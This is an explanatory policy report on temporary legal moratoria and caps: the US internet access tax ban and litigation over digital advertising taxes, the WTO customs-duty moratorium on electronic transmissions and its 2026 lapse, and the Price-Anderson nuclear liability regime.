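The 1998 Act created the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce and gave it 18 months to study the taxation of online and other remote sales and report to Congress. Governor Jim Gilmore of Virginia chaired the 19-member commission. It included people on both sides of the tax question, among them state and local officials and executives from companies such as America Online, Charles Schwab and Gateway.

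Congress had required the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce to reach a two-thirds majority, or 13 of 19 votes, for any formal recommendation. On March 30, 2000, the commission approved its report by 10 votes to 8, according to InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*. Several members representing the states complained that the report would leave out some minority views. The commission nevertheless declared in a press release, *Commission Approves Report to Congress* (2000), that it had accomplished its mission. Thierer (2000), in *After the Net Tax Commission*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described a year of "seemingly endless political grandstanding".

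The two-thirds rule should have shown Congress which proposals both business and the states supported. No proposal on the main tax questions had that support, which was useful to know, but legislators who liked the majority's plan could still use it. House Speaker Dennis Hastert welcomed the report and announced that Congress would soon vote on a five-year extension. Congress eventually passed an extension of about two years, after the moratorium had lapsed.

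A House hearing also discussed the commission's report in April 2000. *The Report of the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* (House Committee on Commerce, 2000) reprints a study by Robert Cline and Thomas Neubig, who concluded that the internet had not significantly reduced state and local revenue in 1998. That finding covers a single year early in the history of online commerce, so it is little evidence of what happened in the decades that followed.

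Later estimates are larger and cover only access taxes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wanted the moratorium to end, calculated in 2014 that the moratorium could cost states and localities as much as $6.5 billion a year. The center assumed that every state and local government with a sales tax would apply it to internet access. Some would probably have chosen not to, as several of the grandfathered states did, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

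In 2006 the Government Accountability Office published the two reports that the 2004 renewal had ordered. It concluded that the moratorium's effect on revenue would vary by state, and that broadband was widely available but gaps in rural areas were hard to measure. Congress had both reports when it passed the seven-year renewal in 2007. None of the later renewals ordered another study.

It is harder to establish whether the ban brought more people online. The Congressional Research Service cites 2013 figures showing that 24% of adults with incomes below $30,000 did not use the internet, compared with 4% of those with incomes above $75,000. But only about 6% of the people who stayed offline gave the cost of access as their reason. If that share also held among poorer adults, cost kept about 1.4% of them offline (6% of 24%). Sales tax would have been a small part of that cost. A 7% tax, for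 example, would add $3.50 to a $50 monthly bill.

These numbers suggest a modest effect by 2013, but most respondents lived in states that could not tax access, so the survey cannot show how many of them would have cancelled if their bill had included a tax. The effect may also have been larger around 2000, when fewer people had decided whether the internet was worth paying for.

### An infant industry that grew up

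The original case for the moratorium was that the industry was young. Bloomberg Tax's *Comcast Files First Challenge to Washington Digital Ad Tax* (2025) describes the Act as a measure to protect "fledgling online commerce". Economists call this an infant-industry argument. It holds that a new business deserves protection until it can compete without help, and so it supports a temporary measure.

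In economic terms, a person who goes online also benefits the people and businesses already there, who gain someone to write to or sell to. Buyers tend to ignore this wider benefit when they decide whether access is worth the price, so too few subscribe. Exempting access from tax lowers the price and moves the number of users closer to the best level for society. The Congressional Research Service accepted this reasoning in part, but noted that the exemption also goes to the many households that would have subscribed even with the tax. Help aimed at people who struggle to afford access would cost less for each new user.

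The states objected to losing revenue and control over their own taxes. They could also point to unequal treatment, since callers often pay sales tax on ordinary telephone service but no tax on the internet connection they use to make the same calls through a free application. As more services moved online, the untaxed share of the economy would grow without any decision by a state legislature.

Both the infant-industry argument and its more exact version weaken over time. Some scholars argue that each additional user adds less benefit as the network grows, and that extra users may eventually make the network worse for others by congesting it. On that view, the economic case for the ban was weaker in 2016, when Congress made it permanent, than at any earlier renewal.

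By then, equal treatment had become a more important reason. The argument for banning discriminatory taxes does not depend on the industry's age, because a mature online business can object to a special tax as reasonably as a new one. The ban on access taxes is harder to defend this way, because it requires states to treat internet access more favourably than telephone service. Affordability remains an argument for it, although the 2013 figures suggest that the exemption did little for people who were still offline.

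### Disputes over what the Act covers

The first long dispute was over what counted as internet access. In the early 2000s some states taxed DSL, a form of broadband carried over telephone lines, arguing that it was a telecommunications service. In 2004 Congress added DSL to its 1998 definition of internet access and gave the states that already taxed it until November 2005 to stop. The same law excluded telephone calls carried over the internet, which protected the states' existing revenue from telephone taxes.

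Since then, much of the litigation has been about what counts as "similar". A state breaks the Act if it taxes something online but does not generally tax similar things sold by other means, and Congress never defined similarity. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that imposed tax duties on retailers for online advertising with codes for tracing sales, but not for print or broadcast advertising with similar codes. Other courts have sided with governments. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court let Chicago apply its amusement tax to streaming services, although the city exempted live performances and jukeboxes. The judges thought streaming was closer to the amusements the city did tax.

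### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

The most important test so far concerns the digital advertising tax that Maryland adopted in 2021, the first in the country. It applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least $100 million and at least $1 million from digital advertising in the state. The rate started at 2.5% and reached 10% for companies with more than $15 billion in worldwide revenue. Maryland expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year to help pay for schools, according to the Associated Press report *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (ABC News, 2026). The state had no statewide tax on advertising in newspapers, on billboards or on broadcast television.

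On August 14, 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, a state agency that hears tax appeals, ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming company Peacock and ordered refunds with interest. Much of the analysis in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) concerns the word "similar", on which the court had heard two days of evidence. The state's expert, the marketing professor Kenneth Wilbur, testified that digital advertising has a different business model from other advertising, and counted automation and electronic feedback among its key features. Apple's expert, the consultant Bruce Biegel, answered that automation changed the process but not the buyers, audiences or objectives.

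The court conceded that this "may be a close question in the abstract", but decided it by looking at purpose. It considered digital and printed advertising similar because all advertising tries to make people buy something or take some other action.

That test is open to challenge because other courts have not always used it. In 2023 an Arizona appeals court allowed a tax on online payroll software even though the state did not tax payroll work done by hand. Both serve the same purpose, but the court held that automation had changed the nature of the transaction. The Maryland court said that case was different because it compared software with human labour. But the state of Maryland had argued that automation changed advertising too, so an appeals court could find the two cases more alike than the Maryland court did.

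Maryland also challenged the Internet Tax Freedom Act itself. The Supreme Court held in a 2018 sports betting case that Congress may not order state legislatures to pass or keep particular laws, and Maryland argued that the Act does something similar by barring states from imposing certain taxes. The tax court rejected this argument because Congress has full authority over interstate commerce, according to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026). If a higher court disagreed, the ban on access taxes would be at risk along with the rest of the Act.

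Maryland appealed in September 2026, as MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) reported. To save its tax, the state must win on both the federal Act and the Constitution. The court found the tax unconstitutional partly because the rate depended on worldwide revenue that had nothing to do with Maryland. A state could fix that problem by charging a flat rate on local advertising revenue, but the federal Act would still apply.

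### The Act against newer taxes

Illinois, Utah and Washington all passed laws resembling Maryland's in the year before the ruling, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Maryland digital ad tax rulings shift debate to what comes next* (2026). All three now face lawsuits. The Utah Taxpayers Association sued in August, alleging a violation of federal law, as Winslow (2026) reported in *Utah sued over its new digital 'targeted advertising tax'*. In September NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged Illinois's 10% tax on targeted advertising and its fee on social media platforms. A cryptocurrency trade group has invoked the Act against Illinois's 0.2% tax on digital assets.

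Chicago's social media tax is also in dispute. The city charges companies $0.50 a month for each consumer above the first 100,000 whose data they collect, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax*. In *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee* (Talamonti, 2026), a NetChoice lawyer said the state's fee and the city's tax were so similar that together they raised a double taxation problem under the Act. That argument may be hard to win, because a state and a city can both charge sales tax on the same transaction. NetChoice would probably have to show that these charges are not sales taxes.

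States that want revenue from online advertising can more safely tax advertising in every medium. The Maryland court suggested that such a tax might have survived, and Hawaii and New Mexico already tax advertising generally, according to the tax software company Avalara (2026). Washington has partly followed this approach by extending its ordinary sales tax to advertising and other services. In 2026 its legislature voted to end the extension for many of the other services from 2029 but kept it for advertising, according to Horowitz, Johnson and colleagues (2026). A Comcast subsidiary argues in its suit that Washington still exempts most offline advertising. The Act requires only that a state "generally" tax the offline equivalent, so the Washington courts may have to decide how many exemptions a general tax can have.

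## Customs duties on digital transmissions: renewed for 28 years, then lapsed

Five months before the US Congress paused taxes on internet access, trade ministers made a similar promise about customs duties, the charges that governments collect on imports. At a WTO conference in Geneva on May 20, 1998, they declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Few products crossed borders electronically at the time, so the promise cost governments little revenue. They could still tax digital sales and company profits.

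The moratorium was legally weaker than either of the US pauses. As the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) explains, ministers adopted it outside the treaties covered by the WTO's dispute procedure. If a member had broken the moratorium, the others could not have brought a case or retaliated under WTO rules on that ground alone.

Ministers also asked for a study of electronic commerce. In September 1998 the General Council, which takes WTO decisions between ministerial conferences, adopted a work programme on the subject. It gave four specialised bodies questions about goods, services, intellectual property and development. For example, one was to examine how customs officers would value a digital import and determine where it came from, and another was to study how online trade would affect developing countries' finances. The General Council kept the issue of customs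 duties for itself.

Members renewed the moratorium for 28 years without settling these questions. In published statements to the General Council in May 2026, the US ambassador to the WTO, Joseph Barloon, said the programme "never achieved what it was intended to achieve" (Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*). The United States had little reason to praise the programme, since it had proposed a permanent moratorium that didn't mention it. But Deborah Elms, a trade policy specialist writing about the 14th ministerial conference (MC14), also judged that the work had never really taken off (Elms (2026), in *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*).

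### What counts as an electronic transmission

The moratorium's scope was the most basic question left open. The 1998 texts defined "electronic commerce" but not "electronic transmissions". When someone downloads a film from abroad, the transmission could be just the signal carrying the film, or it could include the film itself, which accounts for nearly all the value. IISD identifies three main readings.

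| Reading | What the moratorium covered | Film downloaded from abroad | Data hosting bought from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The signal only | Duty possible on the film's value | Duty possible |
| Intermediate | Digital versions of goods once traded physically | Duty barred | Outside the moratorium |
| Broad | The signal and everything it carries | Duty barred | Duty barred |

Indonesia acted on the narrow view in 2018 by adding a heading for software and other digital goods to its customs tariff, with a duty of zero. It is the only member known to have added such a heading. Supporters of the broad reading, among them Japan, Canada, Costa Rica and Singapore, replied that a ban on taxing the signal alone would be almost meaningless. The European Union had long argued instead that electronic transmissions can be services and that customs duties do not apply to services.

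Some developing countries feared that other WTO members might use the broad reading to claim more access to their services markets than they had agreed to give. Under the WTO's services agreement, each member lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers and the limits it keeps, and many developing countries had promised little on services supplied from abroad. Defenders of the broad reading answered that sorting every transmission into goods or services would be complex and would give governments an opening for protectionism.

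Elms describes the term as deliberately ambiguous. The ambiguity allowed Indonesia to prepare for duties while maintaining that it was keeping its promise. It also made the cost of the moratorium very hard to calculate.

### Why estimates of lost revenue differ

As films, books and software moved online, governments stopped collecting the duties they had charged on discs and printed copies. According to IISD, those duties make up only a small part of the revenue in dispute. The larger part is money some governments would like to raise from digital services supplied across borders.

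Concern about lost revenue is greatest in developing countries, which tend to rely more on customs duties. IISD cites a 2019 paper by Banga for the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in support of this concern. For the opposing view, it cites work by Andrenelli and López González (2019) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank. These opposing studies generally conclude that duties would raise little, that consumption taxes would raise money more efficiently, and that the harm from higher prices would probably exceed the revenue gained. The argument became heated, and Fritz and Evenett (2022) promised in a title to correct "misleading empirical evidence".

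The two camps start from different assumptions, which can greatly change the estimated revenue loss. Suppose a country imports $1 billion of digitised goods and $4 billion of other digital services a year, and would charge a 10% duty. The moratorium costs it up to $100 million a year on the intermediate reading and $500 million on the broad reading. If the duty reduced purchases by a fifth, and officials could trace only half of the rest, the $500 million would shrink to $200 million. The country would still have to pay for collection, and it might lose other tax revenue if businesses that depend on foreign software became less competitive.

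Estimates also depend on which tariff rates they use. WTO members agree to maximum rates for goods but often charge less, so an estimate based on the maximum rates will be higher than one based on the rates governments actually charge.

On the narrow reading, the moratorium covers only the signal and costs governments almost nothing, because they were always free to charge duty on the content. A government that accepts this reading therefore cannot easily argue that the moratorium has deprived its treasury of large sums, but it can argue that uncertainty about the moratorium's scope deterred it from trying to charge duty on content.

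Some governments wanted duties to protect young digital firms from large foreign competitors, as well as to raise revenue. Supporters of the US moratorium had used the same infant-industry argument against taxes. Rich countries can subsidise such firms, but poorer ones often have little to offer besides tariffs. Critics responded that protection would work only in countries or regions with a market large enough to sustain the protected firms.

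The usual advice to tax consumption or profits instead is also hard to follow. Many developing countries have weak tax systems, international talks on dividing the right to tax large companies have stalled, and the United States has threatened trade measures against countries that tax digital services. IISD reports that some commentators therefore warned against a permanent moratorium, which would rule out customs duties while the alternatives were under pressure.

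### From routine renewal to bargaining chip

The moratorium normally ran from one ministerial conference to the next, about two years. It lapsed twice in its early years, when conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other subjects. Members restored it retrospectively in 2001 and again by a General Council decision in August 2004. The 2026 expiry was the first to result from a dispute over the moratorium's own terms. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026) describes it as the first expiry, which leaves out the two early lapses.

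Because every renewal needed consensus, any member could demand something in return for not objecting. A government with no plans to charge digital duties had little at stake either way, so it could use its consent to bargain with countries that cared a great deal. Elms writes that some members came to treat the moratorium as a useful "hostage" in negotiations on other subjects. Members also tied the moratorium to the work programme, so supporters of renewal and supporters of further study could each withhold what the other wanted.

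Renewal became openly difficult at the 2022 conference in Geneva, where India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block it. Members reached agreement only in the last days. For the first time, they set an expiry date, agreeing that the moratorium would end by March 31, 2024 unless ministers or the General Council extended it. In 1998 members had adopted a programme to study the subject, and they now promised to examine the moratorium's scope, definition and impact more closely.

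The 2024 renewal was stricter. Members agreed that both the moratorium and the work programme would expire at the next ministerial conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first. This time the text did not mention an extension. Members could still adopt a new decision, but several observers took the wording as final. *Online Tariffs?* (Amon and Krummenacher, 2024) says that the WTO renewed the moratorium "seemingly for the last time".

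Renewing the moratorium for two years at a time let members use it as a bargaining chip at every conference, which a permanent moratorium would have prevented. This helps explain why the final dispute was about the length of the renewal, even though neither side was asking for duties to begin.

### The failure at Yaoundé

Ministers considered several proposals when they met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from March 26 to 30, 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted a permanent moratorium with a broad definition of "transmissions" that included content. Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries separately proposed renewing the existing moratorium until the next conference, continuing the work programme and leaving the term undefined as before.

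During the talks, India and South Africa dropped their demand that the moratorium expire, and the United States dropped its demand that it be permanent. Negotiators drafted a compromise that would extend it for four years plus a one-year buffer, ending in 2031 according to a reprinted Reuters report (Malheiros, 2026, *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal on e-commerce duties*). The US government and IISD give the end date as December 31, 2030. Brazil later offered a four-year extension with a review halfway through, but other members did not support it, and negotiators ran out of time.

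USTR blamed Brazil and Turkey for the end of the moratorium, saying they "would rather let it lapse after 28 years" than accept an offer that 164 members had agreed to. Barloon later stressed how much the United States had conceded. It had accepted new language on development and agreed to extend for just as long a separate moratorium, which it disliked, on certain complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement. He also called a permanent moratorium a "litmus test" of whether the WTO could still be relevant.

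A Brazilian diplomat told Reuters that Brazil objected because digital trade was changing too fast for a long commitment and "the U.S. wanted the sky". But diplomatic sources told AFP that Brazil was protesting against the lack of progress on agriculture, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil’s objection pushes crunch WTO talks down to the wire* (2026). Brazil's position in May, described below, suggests that agriculture mattered a good deal.

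After the conference, Turkey called for a clear definition of electronic transmissions and agreed limits on the moratorium's scope and duration, according to Kanth (April 2026), in *WTO*. It also objected to a four-year renewal, arguing that this broke with the practice of renewing every two years.

Other delegates blamed the United States. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) quotes unnamed participants who said that it had pushed too hard, and that members could have renewed the moratorium for another two years "without much noise". They also claimed that India had accepted a four-year renewal under US pressure. The publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and nobody can check these anonymous claims. But Reuters also quoted a diplomat who said that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had made delegates uncomfortable by suggesting there "would be consequences" if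 the United States did not get a long extension.

The count of 164 to two shows who was prepared to block the compromise, but it is weak evidence of how many members wanted it. Brazil and Turkey would both have accepted a two-year renewal. Greer complained that the WTO could not extend the moratorium "for longer than two years". The United States considered two years too short and offered a longer extension than Brazil and Turkey would accept. Under the 2024 decision, their disagreement ended the moratorium on March 30.

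### Talks in Geneva after the lapse

Members left the compromise open until the General Council met on May 6 and 7. Turkey announced there that it would no longer block the compromise, leaving Brazil as the only country still doing so. Geneva Watch, a newsletter on the agricultural negotiations, reported in *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) that Brazil still wanted a renewable term of at most two years, but had signalled that it might reconsider if other members genuinely committed to negotiating on agriculture.

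The United States withdrew its offer when the meeting ended. The moratorium on intellectual property complaints, which had also lapsed at Yaoundé, was not revived. The failure to renew the duties moratorium therefore ended that moratorium as well, along with the work programme on electronic commerce, the main forum for studying the disputed questions.

The Council's new chair, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, said she would consult members. The October meeting still produced no decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Members had not yet decided then where or when ministers would next meet.

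### Promises among smaller groups

Many governments replaced the lapsed moratorium with narrower commitments. At the Yaoundé conference, 66 WTO members, later 67, agreed to bring an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves once 45 had ratified it. The agreement would permanently bar them from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint release by Australia, Japan and Singapore, puts the original 66 members' share of world trade at about 70%.

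The United States stayed out of that agreement and organised its own. Its partners declared that from May 8, 2026 they would continue not to charge one another duties on transmissions or their content. The declaration had 21 signatories in May. By September 1 it had 25, including Britain and the European Union, according to Kanth (September 2026), in *WTO*. The signatories invited every other WTO member to join, aiming to eventually restore a commitment by all members.

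The larger agreement faces the same consensus rule as the moratorium because its participants want to add it to the WTO's rulebook. In July, India asked what institutional basis the interim arrangements had, and Pakistan, Brazil and the United States also questioned their status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October, the United States said the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives ratifications, and the European Union defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

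Countries are also making bilateral commitments not to impose customs duties on digital transmissions. On December 1, 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea* reported that a European Parliament committee had voted 32 to five to back an agreement that permanently bans such duties. The United States has obtained similar commitments in recent tariff deals. IISD cites an analysis of nine of these deals, which found that the United States had sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other trade, without opening its own market further in return.

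These arrangements can commit their members to more than the moratorium did. Several are permanent, and they adopt the broad definition that WTO members as a whole never accepted. A country outside them is now free to charge duties, but its exporters may lose the promise of duty-free treatment that the moratorium gave everyone.

### A new freedom that governments have hardly used

The lapse changed the law more than practice. Nowak (2026) reports in *The WTO's 28-year ban on customs duties for digital transmissions lapsed* that no member charged duties on electronic transmissions while the moratorium was in force, and that none had announced plans to legislate for them as of early April 2026. In July, IISD still described such duties as something countries might eventually introduce.

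Practical obstacles probably did more than the moratorium to keep governments from imposing these duties. A customs officer can inspect a crate of discs at a port, but to tax a software update, officials would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, when it entered the country and where it came from. Elms writes that there is currently no practical way to collect such duties, and that even Indonesia, which created tariff lines for them, had no clear plan for doing so. Indonesia has since promised the United States that it will remove those lines, under a framework announced in July 2025, eight months before the moratorium expired.

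Businesses nonetheless lost some certainty. A company selling software abroad could once rely on one promise that covered every WTO member. It must now check which agreements apply in each market, how they define a transmission, and whether they allow exceptions. This is hardest for small firms.

The first workable methods for charging duties may come from regional agreements. Members of the African Continental Free Trade Area have agreed not to charge duties on each other's digital products, provided the products meet rules of origin. To apply those rules, officials will have to work out how to determine where a digital product originates, a question the WTO's work programme took up in 1998.

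## Time-limited liability protection: nuclear power, rocket launches and the Y2K bug

A liability cap suspends the existing rule that whoever is legally responsible for harm must pay for all of it, whereas moratoria on safety rules, taxes and customs duties hold back measures that governments might introduce. Legislatures have granted liability caps, sometimes for a fixed term, to new industries that could not buy enough insurance.

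Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and a new industry has none. If one accident could also cost more than any single firm owns, insurers will cover only part of the risk, and investors may stay away. A bankrupt company also cannot pay accident victims, whatever a court awards.

American nuclear power faced this difficulty after 1954, when Congress opened the field to private companies. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the lack of insurance as a significant obstacle. Insurers formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover, four times the largest amount any other American industry had been able to buy. A severe accident could still have cost far more, and power companies and equipment suppliers indicated they would probably stay out of the industry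 unless Congress limited their liability.

### The Price-Anderson Act of 1957

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to attract private companies to nuclear power and to ensure that victims of an accident could be compensated. Reactor owners had to buy $60 million of private insurance. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million of their liability, an arrangement called an indemnity. Nobody was liable for damage above $560 million.

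The protection covers everyone who might be held liable, including the firms that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Victims can claim from the reactor's owner without working out which company was responsible. Since 1966, victims of a severe release of radiation have had to prove their injury or damage, its cost, and that the release caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

This system matters to people who live near reactors because they cannot buy their own insurance against a nuclear accident. All US property and liability policies exclude such accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

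### From ten years to more than a century

Congress expected the Act to last ten years, but has since extended the NRC's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065, which would bring the Act's lifespan to 108 years.

| Enacted | New expiry | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 1965 | 1977 | Federal cover shrinks as private insurance grows |
| December 1975 | 1987 | Reactor owners share the cost of a large accident |
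| August 1988 | 2002 | Each owner's maximum share rises from $5 million to $63 million per reactor |
| February 2003 | 2004 | None |
| August 2005 | 2025 | Maximum share rises to $95.8 million per reactor |
| March 2024 | 2065 | More federal cover for incidents abroad |

The table lists six extensions, including the short one in 2003, while the Congressional Research Service counts five. Arceneaux and colleagues also list a 1964 amendment, but it extended the Act only to 1967, when the original ten-year term was already due to end.

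If Congress lets the authority lapse, the NRC can no longer offer liability cover to newly licensed plants, but plants that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate. Existing owners therefore lost nothing when the authority lapsed from August 1987 to August 1988, and again before the extensions of 2003 and 2005. The internet tax moratorium, by contrast, left every provider exposed when it lapsed.

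Several of the early extensions also changed the Act's substance, so the expiry dates did prompt Congress to revise the system. The latest extension, for 40 years, makes such a review much less likely. The 2021 draft report had recommended only 10 years, so that Congress could reconsider the Act in light of reactor closures and new designs. E&E News, which covers energy policy, reported that legislators had put the extension into a package of six spending bills. They acted well over a year before the deadline, whereas Congress has often renewed the spaceflight learning period only days before it expired.

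The United States has also ratified a convention on compensation for nuclear accidents, in force since 2015, that requires each member to have a system comparable to the Price-Anderson Act. Arceneaux and colleagues concluded that letting the Act expire without a similar replacement would be inconsistent with that commitment.

### How the industry replaced the government

In 1975 Congress began to move the cost of a large accident from taxpayers to reactor owners. If damages from an accident at any U.S. plant exceeded that plant's insurance, every owner of a large reactor would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. The industry calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

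The shared fund grew as the NRC licensed more plants. When the agency licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' commitments reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this covered the full $560 million, and the government's indemnity for large reactors ended. The indemnity still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, whose total liability remains $560 million.

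| Source of payment | 1957 | November 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the plant | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| Contributions from all owners of large reactors | None | $400 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | None | None |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

The limit stayed at $560 million for 25 years, while inflation cut the value of the promised compensation by about 70%, from about $5 billion in 1957 to $1.48 billion in 1982 (in 2019 dollars). The law now requires the NRC to adjust the owners' contributions for inflation at least every five years. Private insurance has risen separately, most recently from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

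### Who would pay for a $25 billion accident

Suppose that an accident at one large reactor caused $25 billion of damage to the public. With the 95 reactors that took part in the system in 2025, and leaving legal costs aside, the bill would divide as follows:

- The plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million.
- Reactor owners would pay up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors, or about $15 billion.
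- The same owners would pay a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, which adds about $750 million.
- The remaining $8.7 billion, more than a third of the damage, would have no guaranteed source of payment.

The owner of the damaged reactor would contribute $165.9 million, which is the same amount as the owner of a distant, undamaged reactor and less than 1% of the harm to the public.

Victims might also wait a long time. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full contributions would take about seven years to arrive. Congress set an annual limit to protect the owners' finances. An analysis in the 2021 draft report found that the owners it examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year.

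If damages exceeded the cap, the president would have to send Congress a plan for compensating all valid claims. In 1975 Congress promised to take whatever action it judged necessary after such a disaster, and in 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" the goal. But the law does not specify where the money would come from, and a future Congress would have to vote for it.

Damage above the cap is possible, though unlikely. The NRC collected estimates of the worst accidents from plants applying to renew their licences. Economic costs beyond the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $200 billion in all, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. It involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar US event would rise to $47.8 billion, because the owners' contributions would apply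 to each damaged reactor.

The largest claims so far came from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. The larger part of the system, contributions from other reactor owners, has never been used.

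### How much the cap is worth

The cap saves reactor owners the difference between the premiums for full cover and for the limited cover they must have. Some defenders of the Act have denied that this is a subsidy, because the government has never had to pay for damage above the limit. The economist Heyes (2002) replied in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that if the government paid his car insurance premium, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

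It is much harder to put a figure on the benefit, and the main estimates differ by a factor of more than 50.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | Up to $33 million (2001 dollars) | Extrapolate from the premiums that owners pay for limited cover |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | About a tenth of that | The same, with a corrected reading of the insurance arrangements |
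| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | About $600,000 | Combine engineers' estimates of accident risk and damage |

The two academic estimates infer the risk of a catastrophe from insurance premiums, which assumes that insurers know the true risk and charge accordingly. Heyes rejected this assumption even though he had used it himself. He wrote that nobody in an insurance company knows the real odds of a catastrophe, so they can't be inferred from premiums. He did not think his own estimate was closer to the truth than the one it corrected, and guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even the bottom of that range is about $40 million a year, more than either published figure.

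The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* relies on engineering models rather than premiums. The office took accident probabilities from a study of a plant in Virginia and damage estimates from a model of a plant in Pennsylvania. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. By this estimate, an accident causing $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years. That accident alone would cost an average of $15,000 a year, so the $600,000 presumably includes other accidents, though the office does not show the full calculation.

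The office warned that its figure was not a precise estimate. It used the figure to test whether the cap matters to the economics of a new plant, and found that even a subsidy ten times larger would add only 1% to the price at which the plant's electricity covers its costs. If that is right, the cap costs the public little, but the industry should be able to manage without it. Yet the industry considers the cap a prerequisite for building reactors in the United States. Investors may worry less about the average cost than about the small chance of losing everything, or they may not trust the models.

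Heyes accepted that protecting an "infant industry" was a coherent reason for the Price-Anderson Act in the 1950s and 1960s, but thought it hard to describe nuclear power that way by 2002. The argument for the internet tax moratorium also weakened as the industry matured. Supporters of the Act now put more emphasis on its benefits to victims, who can count on a large fund and may receive money sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

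### What insurers learned in six decades

If the protection was meant to last until insurers had enough data to cover the risk themselves, that point has not arrived. According to the 2021 draft report, which drew much of its account of the market from the insurance pool itself, underwriters still face the same basic circumstances as the first underwriters did. Catastrophic accidents are too rare to provide a loss record, so underwriters still rely mainly on judgement.

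They have learned a good deal about smaller losses. From 1957 to 2018 the pool received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. Most claims under the Act came from workers, or from members of the public who blamed routine releases for illness or damage.

The pool also found a way to correct its prices without knowing the risk in advance. It puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and refunds part of it after ten years, based on the whole industry's claims. By 2018 it had returned $782 million, or about 62% of the reserve premiums paid up to 2008. Owners had therefore paid more than the claims required, although a single large accident could have used up the reserve.

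Insurers charge more for large reactors and for those near dense populations, and they adjust premiums for a plant's operating record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers appear to successfully price the risk they bear, but policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

Insurers have grown more confident in one respect. Members of the US pool kept about 31% of the risk in 1998 and 66% in 2019, passing the rest to other insurers. But total private cover has not kept up with inflation. The original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, while the limit in 2019 was $450 million. Almost all of the increase in compensation since 1957 has come from reactor owners' promises to pay for one another's accidents, rather than from a better-informed insurance market.

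Engineers had more success in learning without accidents. From 1988 the NRC asked owners to search each plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Those studies showed, for example, that earthquakes and fires could threaten a reactor's core as much as faults inside the plant. The agency has since built its own risk models for every operating reactor. Inspectors use these models to help decide what to examine, but the models can't supply the loss record that insurers lack.

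### Whether a cap makes accidents more likely

A company that does not have to pay for the worst accidents has less reason to spend money preventing them. Economists call this moral hazard. Heyes quotes Ralph Winter, an economist who testified in a Canadian court case about a similar cap. Winter was confident that accidents were more likely when operators were liable for only "a few cents in the dollar" of the potential cost, but he did not believe anyone could measure the effect.

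Owners still have strong reasons to avoid an accident. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the liability claims and legal costs, and Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the plant itself. Regulators can also require precautions that owners would not choose to pay for. Heyes accepted both points but doubted that regulators could remove every opportunity to skimp on safety.

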